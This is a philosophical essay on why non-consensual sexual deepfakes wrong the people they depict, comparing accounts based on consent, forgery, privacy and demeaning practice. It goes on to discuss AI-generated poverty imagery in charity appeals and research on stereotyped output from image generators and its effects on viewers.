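In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) come closer to the depicted woman's grievance with what they call virtual domination. They describe forum users who ordered videos of particular actresses, and sometimes of ex-girlfriends or acquaintances, as casually as pizza toppings. These users wanted power over a specific woman, so the objectification was aimed at her in particular. Rini and Cohen add that feminists who defend some pornography do so because the performers chose to take part, whereas nobody chooses to be in a deepfake. The performer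 whose body appears under the borrowed face did not agree to it either. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also places the central harm in making and circulating the images without consent rather than in fooling viewers.

### How someone can be wronged without being harmed

Philosophers who want to explain why a secret deepfake is wrong without appealing to a wider practice compare it to harmless wrongs, such as an unnoticed trespass. Kirkpatrick adds two more examples. In one, somebody promises not to photograph you and then secretly does. In the other, you owe a man £50 and mean to pay him, but before you can, he steals your chequebook, forges a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. He has only the money you owed him, but he has still wronged you.

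The philosopher David Owens explains such cases by people's interest in deciding certain things themselves, apart from their interest in how those things turn out. For example, you want to decide who walks through your house. If strangers could come in whenever they liked, you would have lost something even if they did no damage.

These examples show that an act can wrong someone without harming them, but property, promises and signatures already come with rules about who decides. People have no general authority over who remembers, describes or draws them. So anyone who claims that people have authority over their likeness, as they do over their house, has to explain where that authority comes from and how far it extends.

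Nearly everyone agrees that assaulting an unconscious person is a grave wrong even if the victim never learns of it, but reactions to secret deepfakes are less firm. Some people see them as no different from private fantasies. Kirkpatrick calls this "a genuine intuition stalemate" and addresses his argument to readers who already think the secret deepfake is wrong. He seems right to limit his argument this way, and the same limit applies to his rivals, because an account of why secret deepfakes are wrong can succeed only if they are wrong.

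### Consent to the act and consent to the image

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that a photograph of abuse involves a wrong beyond the abuse itself, because agreeing to do something is different from agreeing to a picture of it. The person shown in a deepfake may therefore have a complaint even though the events it shows never happened.

Benn's clearest example is a couple who have consensual sex in a rented flat where the owner has hidden a camera. The recording wrongs them even though they did nothing wrong. Outside sex, too, an act can be permissible when photographing it is not, and vice versa. A witness may testify in an English court, but nobody may photograph the witness doing so, while it can be right to photograph a war crime. Benn concludes that a sexual image needs its own consent from whoever it depicts.

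According to Benn, a deepfake can be "of" someone in two ways. The person may be identifiable in it, or it may have what she calls a material connection to them, meaning that the image derives from light that once came off their body. A blurred photograph of your feet is a photograph of you even if you could not recognise it yourself. A face-swapped video normally has both connections, because the maker began with photographs of the person and wanted a recognisable result.

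Benn thinks editing doesn't ordinarily break the connection between an image and the person it depicts, because people have always altered photographs. Nineteenth-century photographers combined several negatives into one print, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists. Phones now apply filters before any other version of the picture exists. If adding a filter to an intimate photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, it is hard to see at what point further editing would.

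Benn argues that a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to its use in sexual material, because that use turns it into a new image. Accepting a website's terms doesn't give that consent either. Hardly anyone reads those terms, and Benn doubts that a person can consent in advance to any sexual image others might make of them.

Benn's argument is strongest where the others struggle. On this argument, the man wrongs the woman in the picture herself, starting when he makes the image, and this doesn't depend on disputed research about what pornography does to viewers. The argument also explains why publishing a genuine intimate photograph without permission is wrong, since distribution needs consent too.

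Benn's rule has two weaknesses. First, fantasies seem to have both connections as well. A man's mental picture of a woman he has seen resembles her, and he has it because he saw her. The rule would have to apply only to images outside the head, and that limit would need a justification. Second, Benn accepts that the chain from photograph to image can break, for example if a single pixel of your photograph supplies the skin colour in a picture of somebody else, but she leaves open where. Image generators make this question urgent. If the chain never breaks, the millions of people whose photographs helped to train a generator could object to every sexual image made with it, even one that looks like none of them.

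### Being shown as you would refuse to be shown

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) objects to deepfakes because they use data representing someone's face or voice to portray that person doing things they did not do and would not want to be shown doing. Part of the argument comes from Kant. Treating other people purely as material for your own purposes ignores that they have wills of their own. The rest comes from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who held that people *are* their bodies rather than owners of them. Faces and voices are how others know us and largely how we know ourselves. That helps explain why women who found themselves in sexual deepfakes told a journalist they wanted to shout "That's not me!" at images that were, in some sense, of them.

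De Ruiter does not think deepfakes are wrong in themselves. Companies are working on software that would give a voice back to people who have lost theirs through illness, for example, and one husband used a deepfake to put his wife on a famous late-night show. De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Intent can matter even when the person agrees and everybody knows the clip is fake. Her example is an extremist politician's team that secretly commissions an obviously fake recording of its own candidate insulting a minority, to win votes from the anger it stirs up.

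Her view applies as naturally to a fake of a bishop endorsing a casino as to a sexual image, a breadth that Benn's mostly lacks. She accepts that nobody is entitled to decide everything about how others represent them online, and she sensibly limits the right to highly realistic footage that manipulates data of a person's face or voice.

Even with that limit, "would object" covers many cases. Many politicians would object to any realistic satire of themselves, however clearly labelled, and it is not clear that their objection should prevail. De Ruiter lists the things that matter without saying how to weigh them when they conflict.

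Kirkpatrick argues that accounts like de Ruiter's work only once somebody else sees the image, since a file that nobody sees cannot disturb a person's standing with others. This objection works against the part about social identity, but less well against the Kantian part, because a man can treat a woman as material for his own ends without telling anyone. De Ruiter says that a deepfake would wrong its target even if only the target saw it, which is close to the case of an image kept secret, though not the same.

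Kirkpatrick's other objection uses an unusual example in which someone exactly recreates an adult-film performer's published scene with a stand-in, then uses AI to add the performer's face. The fake shows only what the performer really did and willingly published. He thinks the performer is still wronged, and that an account based on misrepresentation cannot explain why.

### The forged performance

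Kirkpatrick explains the wrong by comparing the fake scene to a cheque forged by a thief. Even if the cheque is for the right amount and the scene is accurate, somebody has acted in another person's name without authority. People have an interest in being the only source of the actions and performances attributed to them. An AI system that uses a person's face to generate new performances overrides that interest, which Kirkpatrick describes as a right against "algorithmic conscription".

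If using someone's likeness without consent is a kind of forgery, disclosing that the image is fake does not remove the wrong, just as a forger does not make a cheque good by admitting that he signed it. A disclosure label can prevent viewers from being misled, but the person depicted still has the same complaint. Consent does remove the wrong, even if the person later suffers from having given it.

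Kirkpatrick also sees that an authority over one's image could easily become absurd. He lists four things that it must not forbid:

- showing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger whose hair you like
- painting a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph
- drawing a crude and unflattering cartoon of a politician
- using a yearbook photograph as a prompt for private fantasy

The right Kirkpatrick defends is "not a blanket right to prevent resemblance or reference". A painter or cartoonist *depicts* somebody, meaning that the work is the artist's interpretation and is made through the artist's skill. A deepfake program *simulates* somebody by processing data about their face into a new performance. The yearbook fantasy stays in the viewer's head, where other people's permissions don't apply, but a deepfake exists as an object outside the viewer's head.

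Kirkpatrick's account is the most direct answer to Öhman, because it identifies a difference between the fantasy and the file that remains even if nobody ever finds the file. But the line between depiction and simulation makes the wrong depend heavily on the tool. Suppose the hobbyist uses a photograph to paint a highly realistic *sexual* picture of a celebrity or his neighbour. On Kirkpatrick's account he has interpreted his neighbour, not conscripted her, so this wrong is missing, but I suspect few neighbours would be comforted by that. Meanwhile, somebody who asks an AI system for a silly cartoon of the prime minister, based on her photographs, seems to have conscripted her, although the result looks just like the animator's harmless sketch.

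A lawsuit that Kirkpatrick cites in support of the argument also counts against it. The singer Tom Waits won damages from the snack company Frito-Lay over an advertisement in which a human impersonator copied his vocal style, without any algorithmic processing. If Waits had a legitimate complaint about being impersonated, that complaint does not depend on computers.

Kirkpatrick's theory is probably stronger on forgery than on the role of the algorithm. A picture wrongs someone through forgery when it passes for their performance, or at least takes the form of one, without their permission. AI systems make such pictures easy to produce, but a sufficiently good painter or impersonator can produce them too.

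### Does a fake invade anyone's privacy?

People who discover sexual deepfakes of themselves often say that others have, in effect, seen them naked. Koplin and Bhatia (2026), a bioethicist and a health-law scholar, argue in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* that these images do not violate privacy, because an AI system has no information about what the person looks like undressed. It puts her face on somebody else's body, or on an invented one based on bodies in general, so the viewer learns nothing about her. In *Moral Harm*, an edited version of the article in DT Next, they argue that sexual privacy protects facts particular to one person, and that a guess based on what most people look like contains no such facts.

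Benn reaches a similar view for a different reason. If the source photograph was public and innocent, taking it was not an intrusion, and the finished picture only simulates one. Kirkpatrick finds that the secret deepfake fits none of the four kinds of privacy violation that the American scholar William Prosser listed in 1960. Nobody has intruded on the woman's private life, disclosed an embarrassing fact or publicly shown her in a false light. The fourth kind is appropriating her likeness for one's own advantage. Kirkpatrick doubts that this fits deepfakes, since people often make them to harass or amuse. But in the secret case the man has made the picture for his own gratification, which looks like an advantage to me.

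The legal scholar Keren-Paz argues that anyone who distributes a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable person should be liable for breach of privacy, even though the content is false. One reason to agree is that the target may have to talk about her real body or sex life to refute a convincing fake. Rini and Cohen describe a related harm, in which even a fake that nobody believes can force someone into a public denial they should never have had to make. The fake takes away the target's choice to keep quiet about a private subject, even though it reveals nothing itself.

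However, that argument applies only when the image has an audience. Keren-Paz would hold makers liable too, but with an exception for self-use, which roughly covers Öhman's secret case. Koplin and Bhatia condemn the images on grounds other than privacy. They cite the severe distress people suffer when they find out, the way a vivid picture can distort how a viewer sees someone, and disrespect. Only distortion and disrespect could apply to a woman who never finds out, and the distortion would have to be in how the man who made the picture sees her.

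### Räsänen's challenge

All these accounts treat sexual deepfakes as especially serious, but Räsänen (2026) thinks many people are not entitled to that view. *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* argues that the belief that it is fine for adults to sell sexual videos of themselves on sites such as OnlyFans conflicts with the belief that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are much worse than other non-consensual deepfakes. Räsänen insists that he is neither attacking sex work nor defending the deepfakes.

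He compares two cases. Alex makes and posts a sexual deepfake of Bella, and Charlie posts a deepfake of Diane doing something ordinary, such as eating an apple. Neither woman consented, yet nearly everyone thinks Alex did something worse. Since lack of consent can't explain the difference, the explanation must be that sex is special. But people usually defend selling sexual videos by saying that sex is not special and can be work like any other. If sex is special, in the sense of being private and intimate, selling it to strangers looks wrong too. The philosopher David Benatar made a similar argument about casual sex and rape in 2002.

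Räsänen considers several explanations of why sexual deepfakes are wrong and rejects each. He rejects harm as the explanation because an act can be wrong even if its victim never discovers it, and inequality between men and women because it would be odd if sexual deepfakes of men were acceptable. A third explanation is damage to reputation. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 after two men allegedly made and posted sexual deepfakes of her, and nobody would expect a clip of her eating an apple to damage her career. Räsänen replies that if there is nothing wrong with appearing in sexual videos, the public is at fault for thinking less of her. He imagines a racist society in which a fake video of two people of different races talking would ruin them both, and asks whether the video or the racism is to blame.

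Someone who exposes you to other people's predictable injustice surely shares responsibility for it. If a man reveals that his neighbour is gay in a town where this will get the neighbour beaten up, he does him a serious wrong, even though there is nothing wrong with being gay. So reputation explains part of the gap between Alex and Charlie, but not the part that would remain if nobody's reputation could suffer.

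The rest of Räsänen's argument depends on what "special" means. He takes it to mean that sex has a proper use, as a private expression of love, so that selling it is a misuse. But something can also be special because it matters so much who decides about it. A diary is special in this way. Publishing your own is fine, even for money, but forging one in your name is far worse than forging your shopping list. Both forgeries are wrong because you didn't consent, and the subject matter determines how serious each wrong is.

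The philosopher Fiona Woollard gave Benatar this type of answer, writing that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen objects that she doesn't explain why, and he has a point. Benn mostly takes the special need for consent in sexual matters as given. Kirkpatrick's right would make the apple video a forgery too, so he needs something else to explain why the sexual one is worse. A full answer would have to explain why people feel so exposed by sexual images in particular, and how much of that feeling would remain in a society that shamed them less.

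Other sceptics worry about the consequences of everyone agreeing that the wrong is grave. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) treats sexual deepfakes partly as sexual fantasy and warns that ever-broader sex crime laws will fall hardest on marginalised men and unconventional sexual communities. A related article, FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, points to the social value of fantasy and to existing civil remedies, and questions whether causing distress with a fake video amounts to sexual violence. These arguments are mainly about police and prisons, so one can accept them and still think that the man in Öhman's case owes the woman something. But they do count against calling every such image abuse, because the word would then cover both a file kept secret and a campaign of harassment.

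### Paintings and stories

Like the fantasy Öhman discusses, an erotic painting or story about a real person resembles a deepfake in some ways. The Prindle Institute's essay *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions*, prompted by the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024, offers a simple way to rank them. A painted nude and a deepfake may both be made without consent and shared, but the deepfake is more believable. Viewers know that a painter can invent things, whereas a video feels like a record.

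That fits most people's sense that the deepfake is worse. But it can't be the whole difference, since a deepfake with a large label saying it is fake is no more of a record than the painting. The rest may be vividness, because a viewer who knows the footage is fake has still watched something that looks like her. If so, the difference is one of degree, and a photorealistic painting should be grouped with the deepfake.

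Written stories are harder for these theories to explain. A name identifies a person more reliably than a face does, so an explicit story about a named classmate is certainly about her. But it uses no photograph, realistic footage or simulated performance, so neither De Ruiter's right nor Kirkpatrick's would cover it, and it lacks Benn's material connection. That may be the correct result if the writer keeps the story private. If he passes it round the school, she can obviously still complain that he has humiliated her. The same complaint applies to a circulated deepfake, so much of what is wrong with sexual deepfakes in practice is quite old and can be explained without a theory of synthetic images.

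### When the resemblance is an accident

The accounts differ on how a generated sexual image of a real person compares with a photograph taken without consent and with a painting. Some of the answers I give are my extensions of what the philosophers say.

| What the wrong consists in | Synthetic origin compared with a secret photograph | Synthetic origin compared with a painting |
|---|---|---|
| Role in a practice that demeans women (Öhman) | Irrelevant | Aggravating, while painting is not part of the practice |
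| Making a sexual image without consent (Benn) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant if the painter used a photograph; otherwise open |
| Portrayal against the person's will (de Ruiter) | Aggravating, since it also attributes acts that never happened | Aggravating, because of the realism |
| Taking over the person's authority (Kirkpatrick) | Irrelevant, since both override the person's say | Aggravating |
| Revealing private facts | Mitigating, since a fake reveals none | Irrelevant |

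The fact that an image is fake is an excuse only under the privacy account, and it excuses only the disclosure of facts. The table leaves out other wrongs that a secret photograph may involve and a fake does not, such as hiding a camera in somebody's bedroom.

In every row, the maker meant to depict a particular person. Suppose instead that a charity worker asks an image generator for a destitute woman outside a tent, as in the generated versions of the refugee appeal, and the face happens to closely resemble that of a real woman in a real camp. Her cousin abroad sees the appeal and calls her. The picture isn't sexual, but Benn suggests that using someone's likeness in advertising may also require consent, so whether the picture wrongs her is still a question.

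Benn bases the answer on an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and means nothing by the line. A picture that resembles someone is not "of" them unless it has some connection to them. Benn compares this to the case of a twin who objects when an identical sibling appears in pornography. The objection is understandable, but the twin was not in front of the camera. On this view, the woman in the camp has no claim to be asked for consent unless the generator drew on photographs of her. If it did, and the connection between those photographs and the generated image is never broken, she has a claim, but so does everyone else in the training data, including people who look nothing like her.

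Kirkpatrick would say much the same, since he explicitly rejects a right against resemblance. The generator has not used her identity to stage a performance. De Ruiter's right protects people against manipulation of data that represent them, and nobody has manipulated hers. Still, de Ruiter's reasons for the right fully apply to her, because people who know her will see her face in a scene she would refuse to appear in. The picture reveals nothing private about her except by chance. Öhman's approach could condemn the appeal as part of a demeaning practice, but she would have no more of a complaint than any other refugee.

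So on almost every account the charity has not wronged her, and that seems right on the day of publication. It could hardly have asked permission from someone it did not know existed. But the resemblance can still harm her, even though it is a coincidence. If she is hiding from a violent husband, he can recognise her face as easily as her cousin did. If neighbours accuse her of selling her picture, she may not be believed when she denies it.

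Suppose she then asks the charity to take the picture down. The staff now know that donors and relatives will recognise her, so if they keep the appeal running, they are choosing to use a picture that passes for her. None of the theories was designed for this case. Benn comes closest, because she considers whether an *intended* likeness could require consent even if it wasn't made from a photograph, but she doesn't settle the question. I think it could, since she can't change her face and the charity could generate a different one in a few seconds.

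## Can an image of people who do not exist wrong anyone?

A generated face usually doesn't resemble any real person closely enough for a relative to notice. If that is true of the woman outside the tent, the charity has no one to ask for consent and has not overridden anyone's wishes about how they appear. Under the theories about likeness, the picture has no victim, except under Öhman's, which concerns what a practice does to women as a group. Anyone who still objects to the picture has to say whom it wrongs.

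### The case for sparing real people

Charities have a good reason to use AI-generated images of people. A photograph can show a woman's worst day to thousands of strangers and may reach someone she is hiding from. In 2023 the Dutch branch of Plan International, a children's charity, ran a video campaign against child marriage that included generated pictures of a pregnant teenager and a girl with a black eye. When Aisha Down of the *Guardian* asked about it in October 2025, the charity said it had wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls.

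Written out, the defence goes like this:

1. Photographing someone in distress can intrude on them, shame them or put them in danger.
2. A generated picture shows nobody, so it can't do those things to anybody.
3. The generated picture does the same job as the photograph.
4. Therefore, using it instead of the photograph removes a wrong and adds none.

The second step is right except when a generated face happens to match a real one. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a photograph can wrong only the people in it, which conflicts with Bond's guidelines. Their rule against editing a picture to heighten the impression of poverty would make little sense if only the woman pictured could be wronged, since she might have agreed to the edit.

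The defence also compares the generated picture with the worst alternative. A charity that wants to protect a girl who escaped a forced marriage has a reason not to photograph her face, but it could photograph an actor, commission a drawing or show only the girl's hands, and any of these would protect her just as well. Her safety is therefore not a reason to generate a realistic picture of an invented girl with a black eye.

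Some people would rather be photographed than replaced by a generated image. A refugee may want donors to see her and may have views about how she is shown, and a local photographer may need the fee. This is clearest in advertising, where the person in the picture is usually a paid worker who wanted the job, so replacing them protects them from very little and deprives them of pay. In 2023 the clothing company Levi Strauss said it would test generated models to show its clothes on a wider range of bodies and skin tones. Critics asked why it didn't hire a wider range of people, and the company then said that the test was no substitute for hiring them.

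### What aid organisations have published

Some of the images Arsenii Alenichev has collected came from charities, and others from individuals campaigning on social media against hunger or sexual violence. Down saw a selection, which included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. She also found that the United Nations had posted a video with AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence in war. After she asked about it, the UN took the video down, calling it an improper use of AI that mixed real footage with near-real generated material. Plan International, which gave the clearest version of the defence, said it now advises its staff against using AI to depict individual children, so it no longer relies on that defence, at least for children.

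Other charities were angry with those that ran the campaigns. Health Action International's *poverty porn and ai* concedes that cuts in aid budgets could justify the use of AI, but objects that the campaigns returned to old stereotypes. The organisation had adopted an image policy in 2023, with a decision tree for avoiding pictures that misrepresent or stigmatise people. Benest accepts that some organisations have used AI scrupulously, with photographers and campaigners supervising, but wants charities to refuse all generated stock images, because the people who sell them have probably never seen the places they depict.

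Part of the trouble is that image generators seem to reproduce the old pictures. In 2023 Alenichev and two colleagues tried to reverse the usual scene by asking the image generator Midjourney for Black African doctors caring for suffering white children. It could produce the doctors or the children separately, but in more than 300 pictures meant to combine them, the patients were always Black. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) then asked the same program for doctors helping children in Africa, and it produced an elephant as a doctor, supervising the children.

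More recently, another system refused the request for Black doctors and white patients. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (2026) reports that Alenichev told a panel he eventually got the scene with a complicated prompt, but further rounds of generation turned the doctor white and the children Black. These are one researcher's sessions with a few systems, and another user might get better results. Still, the tools returned to a familiar scene, which *Assembling a global health image* (2024), a study of global health photographers, calls the "white saviour" picture. In it, white people in the middle of the frame care for Black and Brown people, usually children.

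### The argument from what images do to viewers

An image of invented people may still wrong the real group it depicts. According to one causal argument, viewers who repeatedly see a group in the same demeaning role come to expect that role and treat real members accordingly, as when an employer assumes that a Nigerian applicant needs charity.

In 2007, the philosopher Anne Eaton made a careful version of this kind of argument about pornography that makes inequality between men and women look sexually attractive. She compared it to smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer in the sense that it raises the risk, even though many smokers never get the disease and some people who never smoked do. Similarly, a kind of picture can contribute to harm without affecting every viewer or being the only cause. Eaton didn't treat the harm as established, and she wanted the sort of evidence that epidemiologists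 collect.

One objection is that donors in Europe have already seen thousands of photographs of destitute Africans, so one more picture, generated or not, will hardly change what they think. Eaton's comparison partly answers this, since no single cigarette makes much difference to a smoker's risk either. But the complaint is then less against the charity with one appeal and more against whoever is responsible for the whole supply of pictures. The argument also then depends on facts about what generators produce and how their pictures affect people.

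### What generators produce by default

Researchers audit image generators by sending them plain requests many times and counting what the pictures show. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) made 10,000 pictures for each request with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from 2023. Most of the people in its pictures of criminals and of poor people were Black. None of the people it depicted as terrorists were White, and Middle Eastern people were the most common group. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men it depicted had beards, brown skin and traditional dress.

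A skewed result is easier to interpret when it can be compared with the real world or the training data. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) and *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) both compare Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers with employment figures.

| Request | What came back | Comparison | Source |
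|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 65% men | About half men in a sample of the model's training data | AlDahoul and colleagues |
| A software developer | 2% women | 20.3% women among US software developers | Sim and colleagues |
| A financial manager | 85% White men | 44.3% men, of any race, among US financial managers | Glickman and Sharot |

White people made up 63% of the faces in the training sample but 47% of the faces that Stable Diffusion XL produced, so the model did not exaggerate every pattern in its training data. The share of Black faces rose to 33%. So a generator may show a group more often and still show it mainly as poor or criminal.

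Newer models have similar problems. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including those of OpenAI and Google. They made 51,300 faces with prompts that named an occupation, a sex and an ethnic or national group but never mentioned looks. Software trained on people's ratings then scored the faces for attractiveness. On both main measures, White faces scored above Black and Nigerian faces in every generator. To check the software itself for bias, the researchers ran it on photographs of real people. It favoured White faces a little, but the gap between White and Black faces was two to three times as large in the generated pictures as in the photographs.

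The software agrees only moderately with human judges, so its finer rankings are not very reliable. The gap is more reliable, because it also appeared when the researchers measured how much higher each group's generated faces scored than photographs of the same group. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), another audit, reports that newer models show a narrower range of ages and portray regions in more simplified ways. Not every measure gets worse with each release, but the problem persists in newer models.

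### What happens to people who see the pictures

Glickman and Sharot tested whether Stable Diffusion's skewed images of financial managers affect viewers. Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. After doing this 100 times, they viewed Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of choices going to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

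The experiment had only 100 participants, but a follow-up gave the same result. The participants also knew the pictures came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts. It might be only an effect of having just seen many men in suits.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments in which Americans looked at six AI-generated pictures and then estimated what percentage of a group has a certain trait. For example, some participants saw six bearded Middle Eastern men, others saw men with varied facial hair, and everyone estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw the stereotyped set gave more stereotyped answers in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, seeing six White chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly raise estimates of how many people in that job are White. People who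 saw the varied set gave less stereotyped answers in all four.

A lower estimate can be less accurate, since most people in some American occupations really are White, so the researchers are too quick to call it a reduction in bias. The experiments show that people treat generated pictures as a sample of the world. If they do, they will learn false things from a stereotyped set, and may learn different false things from a set that a developer has balanced for fairness. The participants also answered immediately after seeing the pictures, so they may have just been relying on the most recent example.

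The evidence against a deeper effect comes mostly from Sim and colleagues, who ran three studies with 1,881 people. The researchers told participants they would be evaluating a new image generator and had them choose prompts such as "physicist" or "nurse" from a list. The pictures actually came from a set the researchers had generated beforehand, so they could control how many men and women appeared. Participants then took a test of how quickly they paired words about men with words such as "genius". A higher score means a stronger automatic link between men and brilliance.

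In the first study, people who saw only objects such as books and phones scored 0.20 on average, and those who saw only pictures that fitted the stereotype scored 0.18, so the stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the link. Pictures that reversed the stereotype, with female physicists and male nurses, lowered the score to 0.10. This effect was weaker in the second study and disappeared in the third. The researchers suggest that a short exposure may not strengthen an already strong association, which is close to the saturation objection.

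Photographs had a longer-lasting effect in at least one experiment. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for pictures linked the occupations more strongly with one sex than those who searched for descriptions. For example, on a scale from −1 for female to 1 for male, people who read about models rated the job −0.32 on average, while those who looked for pictures rated it −0.62. The picture group also scored higher than a control group on a test of automatic associations, and the difference remained three days later.

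Guilbeault and colleagues call the three-day result suggestive because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are. Their participants also had to find, choose and upload 22 pictures or descriptions, which is more work than most viewers do. A donor, for example, glances at an appeal and scrolls on.

Guesses and estimates are only indirect evidence of how people act. Sim and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which people who saw stereotyped pictures from a search engine favoured men more in hiring decisions. The closest experiment with generated faces is by Alvero and colleagues, who had 570 Americans judge applicants for a customer-service job. Some applicants had photographs of ordinary people, while others had retouched photographs or very attractive generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Every participant also judged the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with the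 others.

People who had seen the generated faces sent 72.5% of the real candidates on to an interview, compared with 77.4% for people who had seen the ordinary photographs. The first group also rated the real candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

This experiment tested the effect of comparison with unusually attractive faces, not the effect of stereotypes, so it can't show that a picture of a destitute refugee harms refugees. It also can't show that the faces mattered because AI made them. Earlier raters had given them an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 2.99 for the ordinary photographs, and equally attractive photographs might have had the same effect. The experiment does show that images of invented people can disadvantage real people, since some candidates missed interviews only because they were seen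 after the AI-generated faces. It took place in one session, so it leaves open how long the effect lasts.

Generated pictures can shift people's guesses about a group for at least a few minutes, but there is little evidence on how they affect the way people treat that group. This is enough reason for a developer with millions of users to take the effect seriously, but it is weak evidence that any one charity's appeal has harmed anybody.

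### Can a picture demean a group without changing anyone?

Some critics would object to poverty imagery even if the experiments found no harmful effects. *The Use and Creation of Photographic Imagery in Global Health* (2025) quotes a review that faults such images for "demeaning rather than empowering" the people they show. *Repositioning Global Health* (2026) criticizes them for turning Africans into passive objects of other people's help. These writers also worry about effects, but the word "demeaning" suggests a different argument, that a picture is objectionable because of what its publisher expresses by using it.

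The philosopher Rae Langton gave this argument its best-known form in 1993, when she defended the claim that pornography subordinates women. She started from J. L. Austin's observation that people do things in speaking as well as by speaking. A judge who pronounces someone guilty convicts him, whatever the public then believes. In Langton's example, a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacts that Black people may not vote. In doing so, the legislator ranks Black people as inferior, deprives them of a power and makes discrimination against them legitimate. Any contempt the law later encourages is a further effect. Langton argued that pornography could subordinate women in the same way.

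If a picture can work like this, then a fundraising appeal that always shows refugees kneeling and aid workers standing might rank refugees as people who receive help and never act, even if every donor ignored it.

The usual objection is that a picture's publisher normally lacks the authority of a legislator or judge. The legal philosopher Leslie Green pressed this point against Langton, noting that pornographers compete with the state, families and churches, which say different things about women. By this argument, somebody who posts an AI-generated image of a slum labelled "Ghana" cannot lower the standing of Ghanaians, just as a heckler in the gallery cannot convict the defendant.

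Langton responded that authority need not be official or universal. Pornography may have it for the boys who learn about sex from it. This response helps the argument about charities more than it helps many other arguments. Donors have rarely been to a refugee camp and assume that the charity knows what camps are like. When a charity presents an image as typical of refugees, donors have reason to believe it, and no refugee is there to contradict it.

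But if the charity's authority depends on donors believing it, the expressive argument again rests on effects, though it was supposed to work without evidence about viewers. If donors dismissed its pictures, the charity would have no authority over them and so would not have subordinated anyone.

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar writing about discrimination in 2008, offers a way to keep the two apart. She thinks an act can demean people because of its public meaning, which depends on history and on who has power over whom, not on anyone's beliefs or hurt feelings. On this view, seating pupils by race demeans some of them and seating them by surname does not, even if the teacher has the same innocent purpose in both cases and no child minds. The white saviour picture has a meaning of this kind because colonial photographers spent decades presenting Africans as helpless. A charity worker in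 2026 can use the picture without knowing that, just as someone can use an insulting word without knowing what it means.

In 2004, Lawrence Blum described stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that resists evidence. He faults them because they lead people to overlook differences within a group and stop seeing its members as individuals. Even flattering stereotypes do this, though they are usually less bad.

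Blum describes a fault in how people think, so his account applies to the staff member who typed "destitute African woman" and accepted the first result that matched the idea already in their head, rather than to the image itself. That person has failed to see refugees as individuals, whether or not any donor does the same.

The hardest objection for any version of the argument is that no one seems entitled to complain. Trespassing in a garden wrongs its owner even if it does no harm, but no one has the right to decide how other people portray millions of refugees. Refugees themselves disagree, and some would rather have a pitiful picture that funds a clinic than a dignified one that doesn't. If the picture changes no one's attitudes and leaves no refugee worse off, calling it a wrong may only mean that it is tasteless.

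Insults are a better comparison than trespass. A man who mutters a racial slur about a stranger in a language that no one nearby understands has insulted the stranger without affecting anybody. Most people think he has wronged the stranger, not just done something ugly, although no one has authority over what he mutters. If that is right, a group's members can have a complaint about a demeaning picture that doesn't depend on its effects. But the complaint is usually small, about as serious as one about an insult that nobody heard, so critics who call generated aid imagery gravely harmful also need the causal argument.

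The comparison also explains why context matters so much. A museum can display the same picture in an exhibition about colonial photography without insulting anyone, just as a historian can quote a slur. So the person who publishes the generated picture, for a purpose and to an audience, does the demeaning, not the picture itself.

### What generation adds

Both arguments so far also apply to photographs, since someone who publishes a photograph of the same scene can strengthen the same stereotype and express the same contempt. But generating the image changes some of the conditions.

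AI generators make it possible to produce many more of these images. A photographer has to travel, find a subject and pay for the trip, while a person with a generator can make a hundred pictures of destitute children in a morning. If the causal argument is about the total supply of images, as Eaton's comparison with smoking suggests, the added volume matters even though no individual picture is worse than its photographic equivalent. But people see only some of the pictures that are made, and nobody has good figures for how many generated pictures of poverty donors see, so it is hard to say how much total exposure has grown.

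Image generators also give many users the same defaults. Photographers have different prejudices from one another, and they work in places that can surprise them. A generator that tends to show doctors as white does so for every charity that uses it, and users then choose from the images it offers. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults on which generated images people select. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the options were stereotyped. Making them aware of the problem did not stop them from picking stereotypes they considered harmless, so the options themselves matter more than a warning to users.

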